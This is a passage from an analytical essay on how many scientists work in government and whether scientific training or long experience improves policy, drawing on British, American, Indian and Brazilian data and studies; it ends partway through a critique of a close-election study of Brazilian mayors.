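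The Scientific Civil Service ended after Fulton's report. According to the 2013 review, nobody has had detailed information since then about who belongs to the government's scientific profession.

Later reforms probably moved many scientists further from policy. After a 1987 report, ministers kept a core of policy staff in the departments and had executive agencies, which employed many of the scientists, carry out policy. In the 1990s they opened more of this work to private contractors. Brian Collins, the former chief scientific adviser, was describing the result of decisions like these when he complained that Whitehall had lost its engineers.

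### Three answers for 2012

The 2013 review gives three figures for the previous year. In the annual employment survey, almost 8,000 civil servants declared science or engineering as their profession (6,436 scientists and 1,540 engineers). The heads of the science and engineering profession in each department reported more than 12,000 specialist posts. Sir John Beddington, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote that an estimated 15,000 people had valuable science and engineering skills. His figure is the least precise because it depends on a judgement about whose skills count.

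Whichever figure is right, few of these people held senior posts as scientists. *Future of the civil service*, the Government Office for Science's summary of the review, counts 69 specialist science and engineering posts among the 3,118 in the Senior Civil Service, the top grades. Economists had 80, although their profession was about a tenth of the size. There was roughly one senior post for every 170 scientists and one for every 15 economists.

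The comparison somewhat overstates the gap. The 69 would not include a physicist who ran a general policy division, and laboratories have fewer senior posts than head offices. But economists would still be far ahead even after a generous allowance for both. Economists are specialists too, so Whitehall does not seem to object to specialists as such.

### What the scientists said about their careers

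The 2013 review also surveyed 2,172 civil servants with a background in science or engineering and 2,165 scientists and engineers who worked elsewhere. About a third of the civil servants had doctorates, twice the share in the other group.

The civil servants were much gloomier about their careers than the outsiders. 41% thought that their wider skills were underused or undervalued, compared with 16% of the outsiders, and only 26% felt positive about their prospects, compared with 47%. Yet 60% said that they were often or very influential in their current role, slightly more than the 54% of outsiders. A likely explanation is that they had a say in technical work but little influence beyond it. Several complained of being confined to a narrow niche, and one felt that managers now employed specialists "solely to provide a signature".

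The Government Office for Science thought its sample was reasonably representative but could not check this, because nobody knew how many scientists worked in government or who they were. The survey was distributed through a network of government scientists and a trade union, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The comparison group also had a larger share of engineers, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect profession rather than employer.

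The reviewers also interviewed 18 senior officials who worked or had trained in science or engineering. Some had heard that a doctorate could count against them in policy jobs, and one had stopped using the title "Dr" until after getting a "proper policy job". Others had met no such prejudice, or thought it was fading. All 18 had succeeded, so their accounts provide little evidence about scientists who tried to move into policy and failed.

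According to the summary, 78% of the scientists worked outside London, which it lists among the profession's problems. The share for all civil servants was similar, at about 80% in 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Statistics* (2025). The policy profession is the exception, with 54% of its members in London. Scientists in regional laboratories are therefore about as far from ministers as most civil servants are, but they are also far from most of the people who draft policy.

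### Counting posts and counting members

In March 2025, 2.9% of civil servants, or about 15,500 people, worked in the science and engineering profession, according to the same official statistics. Clinicians are counted separately. Policy officials made up 6.9%, and 56.8% worked in operational delivery, which includes running prisons, paying benefits and issuing driving licences.

In the Cabinet Office (2025) data, an official's profession depends on the post, not on his or her qualifications. A chemist who writes trade policy is counted as a policy official, so these percentages can't show how many policy officials trained as scientists. Britain has no figure for that, though it is the most important number for a study of who makes policy.

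Trends are not much clearer. *STEM professionals in the UK civil service* (Killen, Castaneda Navarrete and colleagues, 2021) gives an official figure of 16,431 science and engineering staff for 2020, when the civil service was considerably smaller. The policy profession has more than doubled since 2016, adding 19,600 people, according to *Civil service staff numbers* by the Institute for Government, a think tank. The Institute attributes much of the growth to preparations for leaving the European Union and to the pandemic. It also warns that earlier records were worse. About 10% of civil servants had no recognised profession on record in 2016, compared with about 4% in 2026, so some of the apparent growth may come from better recording.

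Another common figure is the roughly 10,000 members of the Government Science and Engineering profession, the network whose guide to scientific jobs appeared earlier. This is not a count of scientists, because the members include non-specialists, according to Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, who heads the profession (McLean (2026), in *Bring science and engineering in early*). Some members work in public bodies outside the civil service, and many government scientists may never have joined. Membership was about 3,500 in 2012, and the rise since then mainly reflects more people joining the network rather than government employing more scientists.

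| Year | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Almost 8,000 | Civil servants who declared science or engineering as their profession |
| 2012 | Over 12,000 | Specialist posts reported by heads of profession |
| 2012 | 15,000 | People with science and engineering skills (estimate) |
| 2020 | 16,431 | Civil servants working in science and engineering |
| 2025 | About 15,500 | Civil servants in science and engineering posts |
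| 2026 | About 10,000 | Members of the profession's network, including non-specialists |

Specialists and deep specialists filled 86% of roles in the Government Science and Engineering profession in spring 2025, according to the profession's new strategy (2026). Engineering accounted for 22% of roles, health sciences for 16%, and computing and biological sciences for 8% each. The computing figure leaves out most of the government's technologists, because the 28,000 people in digital and data posts belong to a different profession.

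The strategy promises a trial scheme by 2027 to prepare mid-career scientists and engineers for the Senior Civil Service. The profession also plans to study what stops scientists from reaching those posts, but it will follow only ten graduates of its training schemes. It may not learn much from surveys either, because only 7% of members answered the 2023 survey.

### Science graduates in the Fast Stream

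The Fast Stream is the civil service's main training scheme for graduates, and many of its recruits go on to senior posts. In early 2023 Simon Case, then the head of the civil service, announced a target for half of each intake to have STEM backgrounds. *Fast Stream hits 50% STEM grads recruitment target* (Markson, 2023) reports that the scheme met the target that year. The STEM share of external recruits was 63% in 2023 and 51% in 2024, according to Civil Service World's *Fast Stream applications climb after three-year dip*. In 2025 it was 59%, or 400 of the 682 successful external candidates, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Fast Stream* (2025).

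The definition of a STEM degree covers any degree titled BSc or MSc, as well as subjects that the universities' statistics agency classes as science. Many British universities award a BSc in economics, sociology or politics, so a recruit can count towards the target without having studied any natural science, engineering or mathematics beyond school.

The target is also easy to meet. Selectors who ignored degrees would have met it in 2025, because 57% of external applicants had STEM degrees by the same definition. Those applicants succeeded at almost the same rate as everyone else (1.2% against 1.1%).

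Recruits to the Fast Stream each join one branch of the scheme, and most science graduates do not join the scientific one. In 2025 the selectors recommended 38 of the 754 successful candidates, including internal ones, for Science and Engineering, and 217 for Government Policy. In 2024 the numbers were 52 and 314, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Fast Stream Recruitment Data 2024* (2024). The Cabinet Office publishes degrees and branches in separate tables, so the data do not show how many of the 217 recommended for Government Policy studied science.

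The scientific branch grew from 18 participants in 2015 to 113 in 2023, according to *We Haven't Had Enough of Experts* (Donald, 2025). Its intake is still very small compared with the 44,310 people who joined the civil service in the year to March 2025. The broader target could matter more in the long run if the science graduates in the policy branch reach posts where they can use what they know.

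### Why international comparisons mislead

Killen and colleagues, at Cambridge, compared Britain's civil service with those of four other countries for the Gatsby Foundation, a charity. Existing estimates put the STEM share of the British civil service at 2.2% to 6.8%, but the researchers analysed job categories themselves and thought 9% to 13% more likely. They put the share at 15.9% in the United States and about 30% in South Korea, and found only poor data for Germany and Singapore.

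The figures depend heavily on where each country puts its laboratories, so the researchers warn against concluding from them that Korea's government understands technology better than Britain's.

Suppose two countries each have 100,000 administrators, of whom 5,000 are scientists, and each government also pays for 10,000 laboratory scientists. The first country employs the laboratory scientists as civil servants, so scientists make up 15,000 of its 110,000 officials, or nearly 14%. The second pays independent institutes to do the same research, so scientists make up only 5% of its officials, even though it has as many scientists near policy as the first.

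Germany resembles the second country in some respects, since many of its publicly funded scientists work for research associations. Britain does a smaller share of its research inside government than any of the other four countries. Between 2003 and 2018, the number of government researchers fell by 19% in Britain but rose by 52% in Germany, 98% in Singapore and 141% in South Korea. These figures cover only researchers, and a country could close its government laboratories without removing any scientists from its policy teams.

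In 2018, 44% of Britain's graduates had studied a STEM field, including health subjects. That was close to the share in Germany and South Korea, although fewer of Britain's were engineers. But only 4% of British STEM graduates went into public service, compared with 7% of other graduates. Killen and colleagues suggest that low starting pay and the small chance of using their training deter STEM graduates. Singapore matches market salaries for STEM staff, and South Korea recruits for highly specialised posts from a database of specialists.

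The researchers are sceptical about whether Britain needs more scientists in the civil service. They note that calls for more come mainly from scientists, and that many of the arguments rest on anecdotes. In 2020, for instance, Patrick Vallance, then chief scientific adviser, told The Guardian that the shortage was "the one thing in my tenure that I want to get fixed". He may well have been right, but nobody had the data to show that there was a shortage.

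### The American departures of 2025

The United States has much better records, which show what happened when the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. The journal *Science* analysed personnel data and found that 10,109 people with doctorates in STEM or health fields left federal jobs in 2025, according to beSpacific's *U.S. government has lost more than 10,000 STEM PhDs*. They were 14% of all federal employees with such doctorates at the end of 2024. At the 14 research agencies it examined closely, departures outnumbered new hires by eleven to one, for a net loss of 4,224.

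The 14% loss among scientists was about the same as the loss across the whole federal workforce. About 335,000 federal employees left in 2025. The Pew Research Center calculates a net fall of nearly 238,000, or 10.3%, which implies a starting workforce of about 2.3 million. So between 14% and 15% of all federal employees left.

These figures imply that the government as a whole hired about one new employee for every three or four who left, while the research agencies hired one doctorate-holder for every eleven who left. Scientists were no more likely to leave than other federal employees, but the research agencies replaced very few of them.

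Formal layoffs explain few of the departures. Even at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the public health agency, only 16% of the 519 departing staff with doctorates had received layoff notices, according to Slashdot's *US Government Lost More Than 10,000 STEM PhDs Last Year*. Government records class most departures as voluntary, but the Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science* argues that many people left because they feared dismissal, disagreed with policy or accepted payments to go. The records do not distinguish between these motives. Ordinary retirement does not explain the departures either, because all 14 agencies lost far more staff with doctorates than in 2024, as The Daily Beast's *US Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump* notes.

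The Partnership, a non-profit that campaigns for the civil service, found that science agencies lost 94,999 employees between September 2024 and December 2025, a fall of 11.9%. That figure covers all staff, including clerks, not just scientists, and the Partnership defines science agencies broadly. About 36,000 of the losses were in health agencies, including those that care for veterans, and 41,000 were in agencies for the environment and public land, which employ many park rangers and firefighters. Agencies in its category for scientific discovery and innovation lost about 6,000.

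The number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12% in a year, after falling by 8% between 1998 and 2024, according to the American Institute of Physics (Zhang, 2026, *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*). The National Science Foundation, which funds research, lost over 30% of its staff. NASA's loss first appeared to be 12%, because many people who had agreed to resign were still on the payroll in December. The January 2026 data put it at 24%.

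The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which must now verify the software for screening DNA orders, lost 17% of its staff. It did not necessarily lose its biologists, since the figure covers all staff and Zhang found that the science agencies' heaviest losses were in administration and programme management. But an agency needs managers as well as scientists to take on a new duty.

The administration and its supporters said they wanted to cut wasteful spending and shrink a bloated workforce, according to Bravender (2026), in *Trump slashed 95,000 jobs across science agencies*. People with doctorates left at a similar rate to everyone else, which fits that explanation. The budget proposals fit it less well because they singled out some science programmes for very deep cuts. For example, President Trump asked Congress to halve NASA's science spending. Congress largely refused to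 cut the science agencies, according to Government Executive (2026), although the administration still reduced science spending by cancelling grants.

In December 2025 the federal government announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year posts. They could help agencies build software and use AI, but they would not replace a toxicologist with twenty years' experience of reviewing pesticides.

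### Laboratories, regulators and policy teams

None of these totals separates the scientists who influence policy from those who do other work. A government scientist may run experiments, inspect and license other people's work, or help write policy, and these jobs carry very different kinds of power.

In Britain, many government scientists work in laboratories and other technical bodies. Killen and colleagues found some of the largest numbers of STEM professionals at the Ministry of Defence, its research laboratory and Public Health England. The Met Office, which forecasts the weather, and a marine science centre had some of the highest proportions. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes economic forecasts, also ranked near the top by proportion, which suggests that the researchers counted economists as STEM professionals.

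In the 2012 survey, most scientists described themselves as "practitioners", who give specialist advice or services, and most of these worked in operations. A smaller group, the "informed advocates", mostly worked in policy and used their scientific knowledge to spot where evidence could help.

Regulators fall between laboratory researchers and policy teams. They make decisions, such as whether to permit an experiment, even if they never meet a minister. The Government Office for Science says its own members are often accountable for decisions as well as advice. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, the CDC and the National Institutes of Health were among the agencies that lost the most staff with doctorates in 2025. Losing a reviewer of new medicines may affect public decisions more immediately than losing a laboratory researcher, but both count equally in the *Science*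 total.

Policy departments can have almost no scientists. Athene Donald, a physicist, recalls that Britain's culture department had "about one" when she became chair of its science advisory council in 2015. The department took charge of digital policy two years later, and she says its staffing then changed. Her figure is from memory, and a culture ministry is an extreme case, but the example shows that a department can become responsible for a technology before it has the staff to understand it.

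The number of scientists a ministry employs is therefore a poor measure of their influence. Suppose a ministry of 1,000 people has 100 scientists, 99 in its laboratory and one on the ten-person team that drafts its rules. Another ministry of the same size has only 20 scientists, but four of them are on its drafting team. The second ministry has more scientists working on the rules, though it might still ignore their advice.

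### China's engineers

China is the usual example of a government run by engineers. In 2002 all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, had trained in engineering or geology. By 2017 only one of the seven members had a first degree in engineering, and the others had mostly studied subjects such as law, politics and economics. The number with engineering degrees rose to three of seven in 2022.

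These men are politicians, not career officials, and the group is so small that two appointments can change the share a great deal. Even the one engineer in 2017, Xi Jinping, studied chemical engineering in the 1970s and then went straight into political and military offices.

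## What studies of civil servants show

In Britain, officials several grades below the top decide much of what a policy says. Staff totals cannot show who makes these decisions. *How Policy is Really Made* (Page, 2006) summarises interviews that Page and Bill Jenkins held with around 150 of these middle-ranking officials for their book *Policy Bureaucracy* (2005).

### The officials who settle the details

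Page divides a policy into broad principles, such as privatisation, and more specific lines, measures and practices. A British adoption law of 2002, for example, had a policy line on the problems caused by lax adoption laws abroad. The measures included legal requirements for people bringing a child who is not their own into the country, and the practices included how port officials treat returning families. The interviewees worked mainly on lines and measures.

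Ministers often gave civil servants little direction. One team had to redesign the formula for dividing government money among local councils, and its main instruction was to make the system "fairer" and "more easily understandable", aims that Page thinks almost contradict each other. Another official had to work out for himself what a white paper, a formal statement of planned policy, should cover. Officials could ask a minister for a "steer" only once they had done enough work to offer a choice, and most mentioned that some of the options might be straw men. Ministers had to approve anything significant, but many officials complained that they could not get the minister interested.

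The details that civil servants settled could determine whether a law worked. Page gives the example of the definition of a dangerous dog, which decides whether a law on such dogs has any force. The length at which a DNA order needs screening is a similar detail.

These officials had little time to learn their subjects. On average, they had been in post for 17 months when Page and Jenkins interviewed them. They were still partway through their postings, so Page estimates the full stay at around three years. Only 4% had already stayed longer than that, and only 31% were doing work similar to their previous job. Most had degrees, but few of the degrees were closely related to their work. One official, told to write regulations for a large agency, had never worked on policy before and had only a diploma in public administration from the 1960s. A colleague's uncle, an MP, sent them material on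 how regulations pass through Parliament.

Officials picked up technical knowledge by talking to other officials, reading, and attending interest groups' conferences. That may be adequate for adoption law, but with a new technology it would leave officials dependent on the companies the rules are meant to restrain.

Some of the officials behind a 2002 law on seizing criminals' assets were exceptions. They had worked in the field for some time and had developed ideas that the Labour Party later put in its manifesto. They resemble the "zealots" in Gailmard and Patty's model, who learn a subject because they care about the policy. The other officials fit the model less well, because they had secure jobs and considerable practical freedom yet did not become experts. A likely explanation is that British officials advance by changing posts, so knowledge of one subject soon loses its value to them.

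In a 2006 review of *Policy Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Paul 't Hart describes these officials as experts in process, who know how to get a proposal through government whatever its subject. Page and Jenkins see an advantage in this, because officials who never settle in a subject are less likely to become attached to an interest group or a pet theory. 't Hart finds their account too benign. The interviews lasted 20 minutes, and the researchers did not check the answers with superiors or outsiders, so officials could easily leave out conflicts with a weak or unpleasant minister. This criticism applies less to the figures on careers, since people have little reason to misreport how long they have been in a job.

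In Germany and Sweden, officials commonly spend much of their careers on one subject. One British interviewee remembered arriving at a European meeting to find everyone in tears because a colleague was leaving after 25 years. The interviews are now more than 20 years old and did not measure results, and Page says he cannot tell from them whether the British system is worse than others.

### Specialisation and promotion in India

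The Indian Administrative Service (IAS) is an elite corps of generalists who run districts and fill senior posts in state and national government. In 2016 it accepted 180 of 465,882 applicants. Officers move between fields such as finance, defence and transport, but some stay in one field much longer than others. *Specialization and Career Dynamics* (Ferguson and Hasan, 2013) used the records of more than 4,000 officers from 1974 to 2008 to find out which kind of career led to promotion.

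The Indian Administrative Service is useful for studying this question because its officers do not choose their own postings, as Eule (2013) explains in an article for Stanford's business school. This reduces the selection effect of ambitious people choosing whether to specialise.

Ferguson and Hasan measured specialisation by how many months an officer had spent in a field. They adjusted for age, education, sex, length of service and changes in the ruling party. In their research review, *The Indian Administrative Service Meets Big Data*, Vaishnav and Khosla report Ferguson and Hasan's finding that junior officers whose specialisation was one standard deviation above average were 36% more likely to win a posting with the national government. Later in their careers, similarly specialised officers were 43% more likely to become joint secretaries, who oversee part of a ministry.

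Selectors' reasons for favouring specialists seem to change over an officer's career. Except in finance, specialising in a field did not make a junior officer more likely to get a national post in that field. Ferguson and Hasan infer that selectors treated a focused record as a sign of general ability. Ferguson says that when someone has moved around a lot, "you can't tell if they're good at everything or bad at everything." Senior posts did match officers' experience, which suggests that selectors wanted their specialist skills.

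Even when officers cannot choose their postings, the postings are not random, because politicians use transfers to punish officials who annoy them. Ashok Khemka, who exposed corruption in several departments, was transferred 47 times in 24 years. An officer who stays in one field for a decade may have done so by staying on good terms with politicians, which could also help with promotion. The adjustment for changes of party only partly addresses this problem.

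Promotion is also a poor measure of good work. Vaishnav and Khosla describe a study by Hjort, Rao and Santorella of 2,790 district collectors, the officers in charge of districts. The researchers estimated how much each collector added to the progress of investment projects and to local economic activity, which they judged from the district's brightness at night in satellite images. Collectors who added more were less likely to qualify later for the most senior posts. If the IAS passes over some of its most effective officers, specialists' success in winning promotion is weak evidence that they do better work.

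Research by Bhavnani and Lee, also in the review, measures something closer to a public outcome. They compared Indian districts by the share of IAS officers serving in their home state. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with a 4.6% increase in the proportion of villages with a public high school. The benefit appeared only where literacy and newspaper circulation were high, so that residents could follow what officials did. There was no benefit for roads or telephones, which other bodies provided. Local knowledge seems to have helped when officers had power over the outcome and were under public scrutiny. This is a kind of domain knowledge that universities don't teach, but it is very different from knowing how to regulate a laboratory.

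### Careers and programme scores in the United States

The best evidence linking officials' careers to results comes from the administration of George W. Bush, which graded federal programmes from 0 to 100. Budget officials and the agencies jointly answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme. Results counted for half of the score, and the rest covered purpose and design, planning, and management. Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton’s Premise*, compared the scores of 614 programmes with the careers of the 245 bureau chiefs in charge of them. (George Pendleton gave his name to the 1883 law that began to replace political patronage with a merit-based civil service.)

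| Type of bureau chief | Had worked in the bureau before | Average months in post | Average programme score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career officials | 71% | 38 | 69.6 |
| Appointees confirmed by the Senate | 25% | 20 | 63.5 |
| Other political appointees | 37% | 17 | 58.7 |

Appointees ran larger and more expensive programmes, which may be harder to manage. Lewis therefore adjusted for the size and type of each programme, the structure of the bureau, and the politics when the programme began. Programmes under appointees still scored 5 to 6 points lower. This difference is modest, about the same as the gap between the 5th and 10th percentiles of all programmes, or between the 90th and 95th.

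Lewis then compared the chiefs' backgrounds to look for the cause of the gap. Those who had previously worked in the bureau scored 4 to 5 points higher. Ten more months in the job added 2 to 2.5 points, although the benefit ran out after seven to ten years. Career officials were 46 percentage points more likely than Senate-confirmed appointees to have worked in the bureau, which explains about 2 points of the gap. They had also been in post 18 months longer, which explains perhaps another 2 to 4 points, depending on how fast the benefit tails off. By this rough calculation, the two differences account for most of the gap, and possibly all of it.

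Experience in another federal department or a private company made no detectable difference to the total score. This counts against the idea that good managers can manage anything. Lewis mentions other possible explanations, such as departments moving people out because they had failed, or giving the toughest programmes to generalists.

A master's degree or a doctorate made no detectable difference either. This doesn't show that scientific training is useless in government, because Lewis recorded only the level of education, so a doctorate in toxicology counted the same as one in medieval history. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 9 points worse to about 9 points better than a high-school education. A doctorate could therefore matter more than experience in the bureau, and this study might not detect it.

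Chiefs who had worked in Congress or the White House did score 13 to 14.5 points higher on one part of the score, purpose and design, which includes whether a programme's purpose is clear. They seem to have been good at turning political wishes into a clear plan, but no better at carrying it out.

Chiefs with fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher overall, as Gailmard and Patty's theory about secure jobs would predict. But Congress grants fixed terms only to the chiefs of certain bureaus, and those bureaus may differ in other ways.

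#### How far to trust the scores

A Republican administration graded the programmes, and those created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower, which could reflect political bias. Lewis argues that any bias would tend to favour the administration's own appointees, in which case the true advantage of career officials is larger than the measured one.

The benefits of bureau experience and time in post, however, become smaller and less certain when Lewis compares chiefs within the same department. The difference between appointees and career officials disappears when he replaces the numerical scores with the government's summary grades, such as "effective" or "adequate". He reasonably considers those grades cruder and easier to manipulate, but a strong effect would probably have appeared in them too.

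Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, repeated the comparison with 1,016 programmes. Career officials again did best, and appointees who came from the president's campaign or party did worst. Managers who had been in post longer also scored better, according to a policy brief from the research centre Vanderbilt CSDI (2013). The larger study adds less independent evidence than its size suggests, because it uses the same scoring system and only 86 of its programmes had career managers. Gallo and Lewis also acknowledge that some executives were simply better at the grading process, which may well include people who had spent years in a bureau.

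Above all, a programme score does not measure risk. Only about 7% of the programmes in Lewis's study, or some 40, were regulatory. A programme that licenses laboratories could earn a high score by setting a clear target for inspections and meeting it every year, even if its inspectors were checking for the wrong hazards. Scientific training is supposed to help people notice that kind of mistake, but the scores were not designed to detect it.

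### Is policy work itself a specialism?

British officials have begun to object to the word "generalist". In *The end of the civil service generalist is welcome*, Grama and Thomas describe a discussion at the Institute for Government between Tamara Finkelstein, then head of the civil service's policy profession; Patrick Vallance, by then science minister; and Aaron Maniam of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. All three argued that policy officials are specialists in how Parliament works, what ministers need, and how to get several departments to agree. Maniam said that Singapore's senior administrators are "specialists in the business of government".

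Finkelstein wants the profession to define and teach these skills. Policy work can look like a "dark art" to outsiders, which discourages people who have no friends in government from applying.

Lewis's results support part of this argument. Chiefs with White House or congressional experience wrote clearer programmes, so political skill is real and transfers between jobs. But that experience did not improve their total scores, and neither did management experience in other departments. Skill in the business of government may transfer well to designing a policy but badly to running one.

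The speakers did not claim that skill in government could replace knowledge of the subject, either. *Whitehall Monitor*, the Institute's annual review of the civil service, concludes that excessive turnover does more harm than good. Turnover is highest in the senior grades, and Finkelstein said that it stops officials there from learning their subjects and getting to know outside experts. Singapore has lengthened postings for its top officials, and Maniam reported that the people who deal with them "loved this". He and Vallance still saw some value in moving between departments, because a person who has worked in two is less likely to defend the territory of either.

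Finkelstein proposes creating communities of policy officials around subjects, beginning with climate and the environment. Officials could then change jobs and win promotion without starting again on a new topic. This looks more promising than telling people to stay in their jobs, because it removes some of the penalty for specialising. But a community needs enough jobs to sustain a career, and although climate policy has plenty, DNA synthesis might support only a handful.

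### The case that Whitehall lacks science

*Science, not ‘Sir Humphrey’* (Virdee, 2025), a paper for the London think tank Council on Geostrategy, argues that better policy skills would not be enough. (Sir Humphrey is the smooth, evasive official in the television comedy *Yes Minister*.) In Virdee's view, most departments understand new technologies only vaguely, so they depend on outside advice and cannot judge whether it is any good. This is the argument from section two about ministries without technical staff. In support, Virdee reports that people outside government told him they were surprised by how little technical expertise they found in Whitehall, even on quantum computing in the science department.

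James Phillips, a former science adviser to the prime minister, says that during the Covid-19 pandemic a review found that the number of people tested mattered as much as the accuracy of the test. It then took four or five months to persuade the officials in charge, who, in his view, lacked the necessary scientific literacy.

An invented example illustrates the point that Phillips says they missed. In a town of 100,000 people, 1,000 have the virus. A laboratory test detects 99% of infections, but the laboratory can process only 10,000 tests. If the town tests people at random, about 100 of those tested will be infected, and the laboratory will find 99 of them. A quick test that detects only half of infections, but is available to everyone, will find 500.

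The comparison somewhat overstates the quick test's advantage, because a real laboratory would test people with symptoms first. The quick test also produces more false alarms. If it wrongly flags one healthy person in 200, it will give 495 healthy people a positive result. Whether finding 401 more cases is worth that inconvenience is a value judgement, though probably an easy one in a pandemic.

An official who knows what a test's sensitivity is and is comfortable with percentages can follow this without a biology degree, and an economist would manage it as well as a chemist. If Phillips's account is right, it shows a shortage of people who think quantitatively, and hiring scientists is only one way to fix that. The account is also only Phillips's side, and the officials might say that they had doubts about the quick tests or could not get enough of them.

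The rest of Virdee's evidence is mostly quotations from former ministers and officials, along with private conversations. This evidence shows that many well-placed people think there is a problem, but it can't show that departments with more scientists make better policy. Virdee does not compare departments. He also blames much of the problem on low pay, a promotion system that rewards moving between departments, and ministers who change even faster than officials. Britain had 17 science ministers in about 20 years.

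Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, similarly accepts in City, University of London's *Bringing science and tech talent to government* that Britain has a well-developed policy profession, but he calls government "critically under-strength" in science and technology at all levels. The proposals published with his comments include opening the science and technology branch of the Fast Stream to people without STEM degrees. So even some people who want more scientific skill in government do not see a STEM degree as the only evidence of it.

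### Scientists who moved into AI policy

Scientists who work on AI policy should know the field well if a science degree gives people a good grasp of technology policy. Weichert, Zhu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 such people in American government and non-profit organisations for *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles*. Each had at least one STEM degree and dealt with AI policy as part of the job. The researchers found them mainly through former members of a science policy fellowship run by the US National Academies.

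The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, but the paper analyses only the answers to one question, about what efforts people knew of to make AI development and use ethical. Nine of the 15 named a policy or proposal that the researchers could identify. Together they named 21, but one person supplied ten of these, and 14 were each named by only one person. Five people mentioned the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and four mentioned the European Union's AI Act. Only one described a specific bill in Congress, a proposal to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control.

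Weichert and colleagues conclude that these experts were generally familiar with AI governance in their own areas but had limited knowledge of the main policies. The physicist from the first section, who moves from studying cold metals to working on AI rules, would probably be in a similar position.

The study can't show that scientists know less than generalists, because the researchers interviewed no generalists. Fifteen lawyers might have named more laws but misunderstood the technology. An open question also tests what comes to mind in conversation, so an expert who didn't mention the AI Act may still have known it well. All the interviews took place before October 2023, when there was much less AI policy to know about. Remembering the names of policies is also only a small part of being good at making them.

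### A science degree or long experience?

The evidence modestly favours long experience. Lewis found a benefit from time in a bureau across a large set of programmes, and the Indian research on local officers also supports this. There is almost no evidence on whether science degrees help or hurt. None of these studies tests whether officials with scientific training make decisions that turn out better than those of officials without it who do similar work.

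It is also unclear what kind of experience helps. Someone who has spent ten years in a bureau knows its subject, but also knows which colleagues are reliable, where the records are and how the budget office makes decisions. Lewis's data cannot separate the effect of knowing the subject from that of knowing the organisation. If most of the benefit comes from knowing the organisation, his results are weak evidence about the value of understanding a technology.

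Nobody can have ten years' experience of a technology that is three years old, so a ministry that needs rules for one has to choose between people with related experience and people with related training. For DNA synthesis, an official who had spent years licensing work on pathogens would bring most of what the job requires. When a new technology has no close precedent, scientific training may matter more, at least until officials have learned on the job. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than a general preference for either group.

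Either way, a government that moves its officials every two or three years will lose much of the benefit. The physicist will leave just as she has learned how AI companies work, and the lawyer just as he has learned what the models can do. Keeping both longer would probably help more than replacing one with the other, and a ministry could do it without deciding which degrees its officials should have.

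A regulator could also help settle that argument. Many agencies already divide routine applications among several qualified reviewers. An agency could assign these applications at random, record each reviewer's training and years of experience with the subject, and have outside experts grade the decisions without knowing who made them. It would then learn more about the value of a science degree than it could from any of these studies.

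## Politicians with scientific training

Very close elections assign politicians to office almost at random. If an engineer beats a lawyer by 20 votes in a mayoral race in a town of 10,000 people, rain on election day might have changed the result. Researchers can compare many towns where an engineer narrowly won with many where an engineer narrowly lost. This removes much of the selection effect that weakens the studies of civil servants.

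Several researchers have used this method to ask whether a mayor's education or career affects how many people die. The evidence on national legislators is weaker because researchers have mostly compared how scientists and non-scientists vote and which bills they propose.

### How a close-election study works

Towns that elect engineers may, for example, be richer or have more factories than towns that elect lawyers, and either difference could affect the course of an epidemic. A close-election study deals with this problem in four steps.

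1. The researchers keep only the elections in which one of the top two candidates had the trait they want to study and the other did not.
2. They subtract the rival's share of the vote from the share of the candidate with the trait. The margin is positive if that candidate won and negative if he or she lost.
3. They record what happened in each town afterwards, such as the number of deaths per 100,000 people.
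4. They fit one line to the results from towns where the candidate narrowly lost and another to the results from towns where the candidate narrowly won. The gap between the two lines at a margin of zero is the estimated effect.

If the line for narrow losers reaches 90 deaths per 100,000 at a margin of zero and the line for narrow winners reaches 75, the researchers would estimate that the winners prevented 15 deaths per 100,000.

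Researchers have to decide how close an election must be to count. A cutoff of one percentage point leaves very similar towns, but few of them. A cutoff of 20 points leaves many more, including some where the losing candidate never had a chance. A sound result should not depend much on this choice.

Researchers can also check that the two groups of towns had similar incomes, age profiles and hospitals before the election. Narrow wins should be about as common as narrow losses, because a surplus of wins could mean that somebody had tampered with the count. The supposed effect should also be absent before the epidemic begins.

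The method's main limitation is that engineers who enter politics may differ from their rivals in more than training, and more data cannot fix this. Chance determines which of the two candidates becomes mayor, but the engineers may still be older, or more often men. If voters dislike engineers, an engineer who draws level with a lawyer must also have some compensating quality, such as unusual competence, and that quality might be what helps in an epidemic. Mattioli, Minello and Nannicini (2025) accept this limitation in *The Demographic Impact of Leadership*, a study of Italian mayors. They treat a university degree as a sign of a bundle of traits and do not claim that the degree itself saves lives.

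### Brazilian mayors in the Covid-19 pandemic

Dos Passos and Cubillos (2023), in *When Science Strikes Back*, used the method to ask whether mayors with STEM backgrounds handled the pandemic better. They counted hospitalisations and deaths from March to November 2020 under mayors elected in 2016. In 98 municipalities, one of the top two candidates had a STEM background. That candidate won in 44 and lost in 54.

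The study's preferred estimate is that a STEM mayor reduced deaths by 103 per 100,000 people, but the average death rate in the 54 comparison towns was only about 80 per 100,000. The other estimates have similar problems.

| Outcome | Average, other mayors | Average, STEM mayors | Estimated effect of a STEM mayor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 | 80 | 95 | −103 |
| Hospitalisations per 100,000 | 304 | 329 | −376 |
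| Number of Covid measures adopted, out of five | 3.7 | 3.5 | +2.2 |
| Share of towns restricting public transport | 0.53 | 0.47 | +1.16 |

The estimate for deaths is technically possible, because it applies to towns at a vote margin of zero, where the death rate could be far from the average. But suppose the towns where STEM candidates barely won had the same death rate as towns with STEM mayors in general, about 95. The towns where STEM candidates barely lost would then need a rate of about 198, two and a half times the average for comparison towns.

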